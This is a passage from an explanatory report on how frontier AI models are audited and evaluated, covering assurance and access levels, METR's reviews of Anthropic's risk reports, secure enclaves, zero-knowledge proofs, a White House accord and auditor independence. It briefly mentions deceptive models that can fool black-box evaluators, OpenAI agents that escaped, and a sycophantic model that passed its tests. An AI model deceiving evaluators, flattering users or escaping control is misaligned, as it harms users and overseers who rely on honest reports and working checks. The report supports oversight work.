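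Suppose the company that supplies the chest-pain tool's model ran a safety test ten times and reported only the one clean run. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably miss the other nine. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the tests and reads a sample of the logs, so she has a fair chance of finding them. But neither level is meant to catch a company that lies systematically. PIP hid its silicone for years, and according to the proposal, an AAL-2 audit can miss that kind of concealment. A regulator should therefore treat an AAL-2 report as good evidence against carelessness but weak evidence against fraud.

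The proposal also calls for the auditor to count a refusal of access against the company unless the company has a good reason, as financial auditors do.

### How much of the model an evaluator sees

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, time and information, but the code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to fill the gap.

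At AL1, evaluators send the model messages and read its replies, with minimal information about how the developer built it. This might suit a minor update. At AL2, they also see some of the model's internal numbers and get substantial information about its training and safeguards, which suits a model with a significant jump in ability. At AL3, they get full access to the internals, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information. This level is for the largest jumps in ability or cases where the release decision depends on the result.

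The chest-pain tool illustrates the gain from AL1 to AL2. Suppose the model gives the word "rest" a 10% probability in reply to a heart-attack message. An evaluator who sends the message once and reads only the reply has a 90% chance of seeing good advice. If she can also read the probabilities, she sees the 10% at once.

Time also limits what an evaluator can find. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Full access to a model's internals would be of limited use in four working days. An audit report should state both the access level, which describes what the evaluators received, and the assurance level, which describes how far a reader can rely on their conclusions.

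Apollo Research has particular reason to want access to a model's internals, because a deceptive model's replies are poor evidence about it. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), led by Stephen Casper with contributions from several Apollo researchers, argues that evaluators who can inspect a model's internal activity find failures they would miss from its messages alone, and that further training can bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show. Both points matter more when testing for weapons or sabotage risks than when testing a tool's advice on chest pain, where the best evidence is still how it answers ordinary patients.

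The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, takes a narrower view of third-party assessments. In its 2025 report on them, it says developers may use them, where appropriate, to check or supplement particular parts of their own work. An auditor in that role would have no general right to examine the rest of the company.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. Outsiders can work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. A version without safeguards would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and software that lets evaluators run internal tests without copying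 the weights. These measures take staff time, which a small developer may not have.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, which investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR has gained more access over time, but the amount of evidence it can't publish has also increased.

In a pilot review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence, and judged the redactions justified on balance. When reviewing another report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

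*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But readers would not see a vetoed review, so the published ones can't show how often outside reviewers agree with the company.

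Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the section of the August report on AI that speeds up AI research. The reviewers saw a private version and extensive other data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But they were less reassured than Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which they thought the models might already have crossed.

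*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said AI had sped up work by less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a test report for the chest-pain tool could also accurately give a miss rate of "under 2%" after measuring 1.97%, and a reviewer would still want the measured rate and its margin of error.

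METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors advance faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

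Public readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has no model to sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators full, unredacted audit reports in some cases.

### Tests in sealed hardware

Some technical methods let an outsider confirm a test result without seeing the model. One uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read.

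Suppose a hospital has 300 secret test messages about heart attacks, and the model's supplier has secret weights. They agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score, and each sends its data to the enclave in encrypted form. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, using a key that its manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature before they release their decryption keys. The hospital never sees the weights, and the supplier can't train its next model on the messages because it never sees them.

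Enclaves slow computation only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% on Nvidia's H100 chips for typical language-model queries, and close to zero for the largest model they tried. Setting up the test is harder, partly because all parties have to be online at the same time. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried enclaves on H100 chips with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

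The method relies on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, American researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use them to fake the protection around Nvidia's AI chips. The attack needs physical access to the machine. A developer that owns the machine has that access, which is a serious weakness because an audit is partly a check on the developer. A regulator would do better to use a machine in a building that neither side controls.

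### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, then publishes each reply with a short proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof with a public calculation, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

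Checking can be much quicker than repeating the work. A language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C. A checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides always match. If any entry in C is wrong, and each number in r has p equally likely values, the two sides match with probability at most 1/p. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. Proofs for neural networks build on related checks and add cryptography so that the checker never sees A.

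Producing the proof takes the most computing time. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo generated a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all 300 heart-attack messages would take about three days, which a company could fit in before a release. Proving one reply in each of the tool's 5,000 weekly conversations would keep eight machines busy all week, and patients can't wait 15 minutes for a reply. Leading models are also much larger. Charnock and colleagues conclude that these tools will probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

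Enclaves and proofs show only that a particular model gave particular replies or received a particular score. They don't show whether the messages were realistic, how many other runs the company made (which is why a second log is needed), or whether patients get the same model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee oversees all of this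 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

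| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They could start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as referring to "minimum internal standards", so each company may end up setting the standard that its own auditor applies. ISO 14971 also lets device makers set their own risk thresholds, but the FDA can reject the result.

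### Who counts as independent

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, and have that firm examine only a few of them. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors. But her description of the gap is accurate, and her main remedies (published methods, disclosed conflicts, independent review of the auditors' work) would also bind her own firm.

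Personal ties between auditors and developers are harder to regulate than ownership ties. Before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Krywko asked two specialists about this in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also expects auditors who work inside a company to befriend its staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

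Both dangers are real, and rotation would reduce the second. A company could keep the same auditing organisation but change the individual auditors every year or two. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. At AAL-3, they think someone other than the audited company should pay. That would remove the incentive notified bodies have to please their customers, but another funder would have to provide several million dollars a year.

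A government body's independence can also be in doubt. The US centre that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two unnamed former officials who said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

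Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. ABC News reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. No evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check while the reports remain unpublished.

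### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor works for the company but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work she checks. Banks and listed companies have had internal audit departments for decades. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that AI developers should have them too, mainly because internal auditors can see more than outside ones and check more often. According to a figure they cite, developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly outside audit could be three models behind.

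They describe three kinds of audit, which would work like this at the chest-pain tool's supplier:

- A model-level audit would check whether the safety tests measure what staff think they measure. Its findings go out of date quickly.
- A system-level audit would check whether the logs capture every test run and whether the alarms reach someone on duty.
- A governance-level audit would check whether the people who approved a release saw the objections. These procedures change slowly, so the findings last longest.

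Outside evaluations mostly cover the first kind. In OpenAI's sycophancy case, the model passed its tests and managers overruled the experts who were uneasy about it, so a governance audit would have been the natural way to examine how the managers weighed those objections.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an audit chief on staff with outside specialists. The EU's code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, and an internal audit department could do that job. Regulators could then use its reports to decide where to look, as FDA inspectors have been able to do with device makers' internal audits since February 2026.

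### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary schemes have already given outside reviewers access that no US law required. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the reviewers more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. The companies and METR had no template and worked out the process together. A law written in 2024 might have required tests that today's models pass easily, and changing it would have taken longer than changing a contract.

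Governments would also struggle to do these audits themselves. If an AAL-3 audit cost even $2 million a year, auditing the accord's six signatories would cost more than the US centre's budget. Private auditors can grow faster and pay specialists more.

A company in a voluntary audit scheme can leave, narrow the scope or choose a more lenient auditor when the findings start to cost it money. Making audits compulsory isn't enough, since PIP's were compulsory and still missed the industrial silicone in its breast implants. Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies after the Enron scandal. Private firms would do the audits, but a non-profit body would set the standards, subject to government approval. Developers could choose any accredited auditor, but an auditor that approved unsafe models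 could lose its accreditation and therefore its business.
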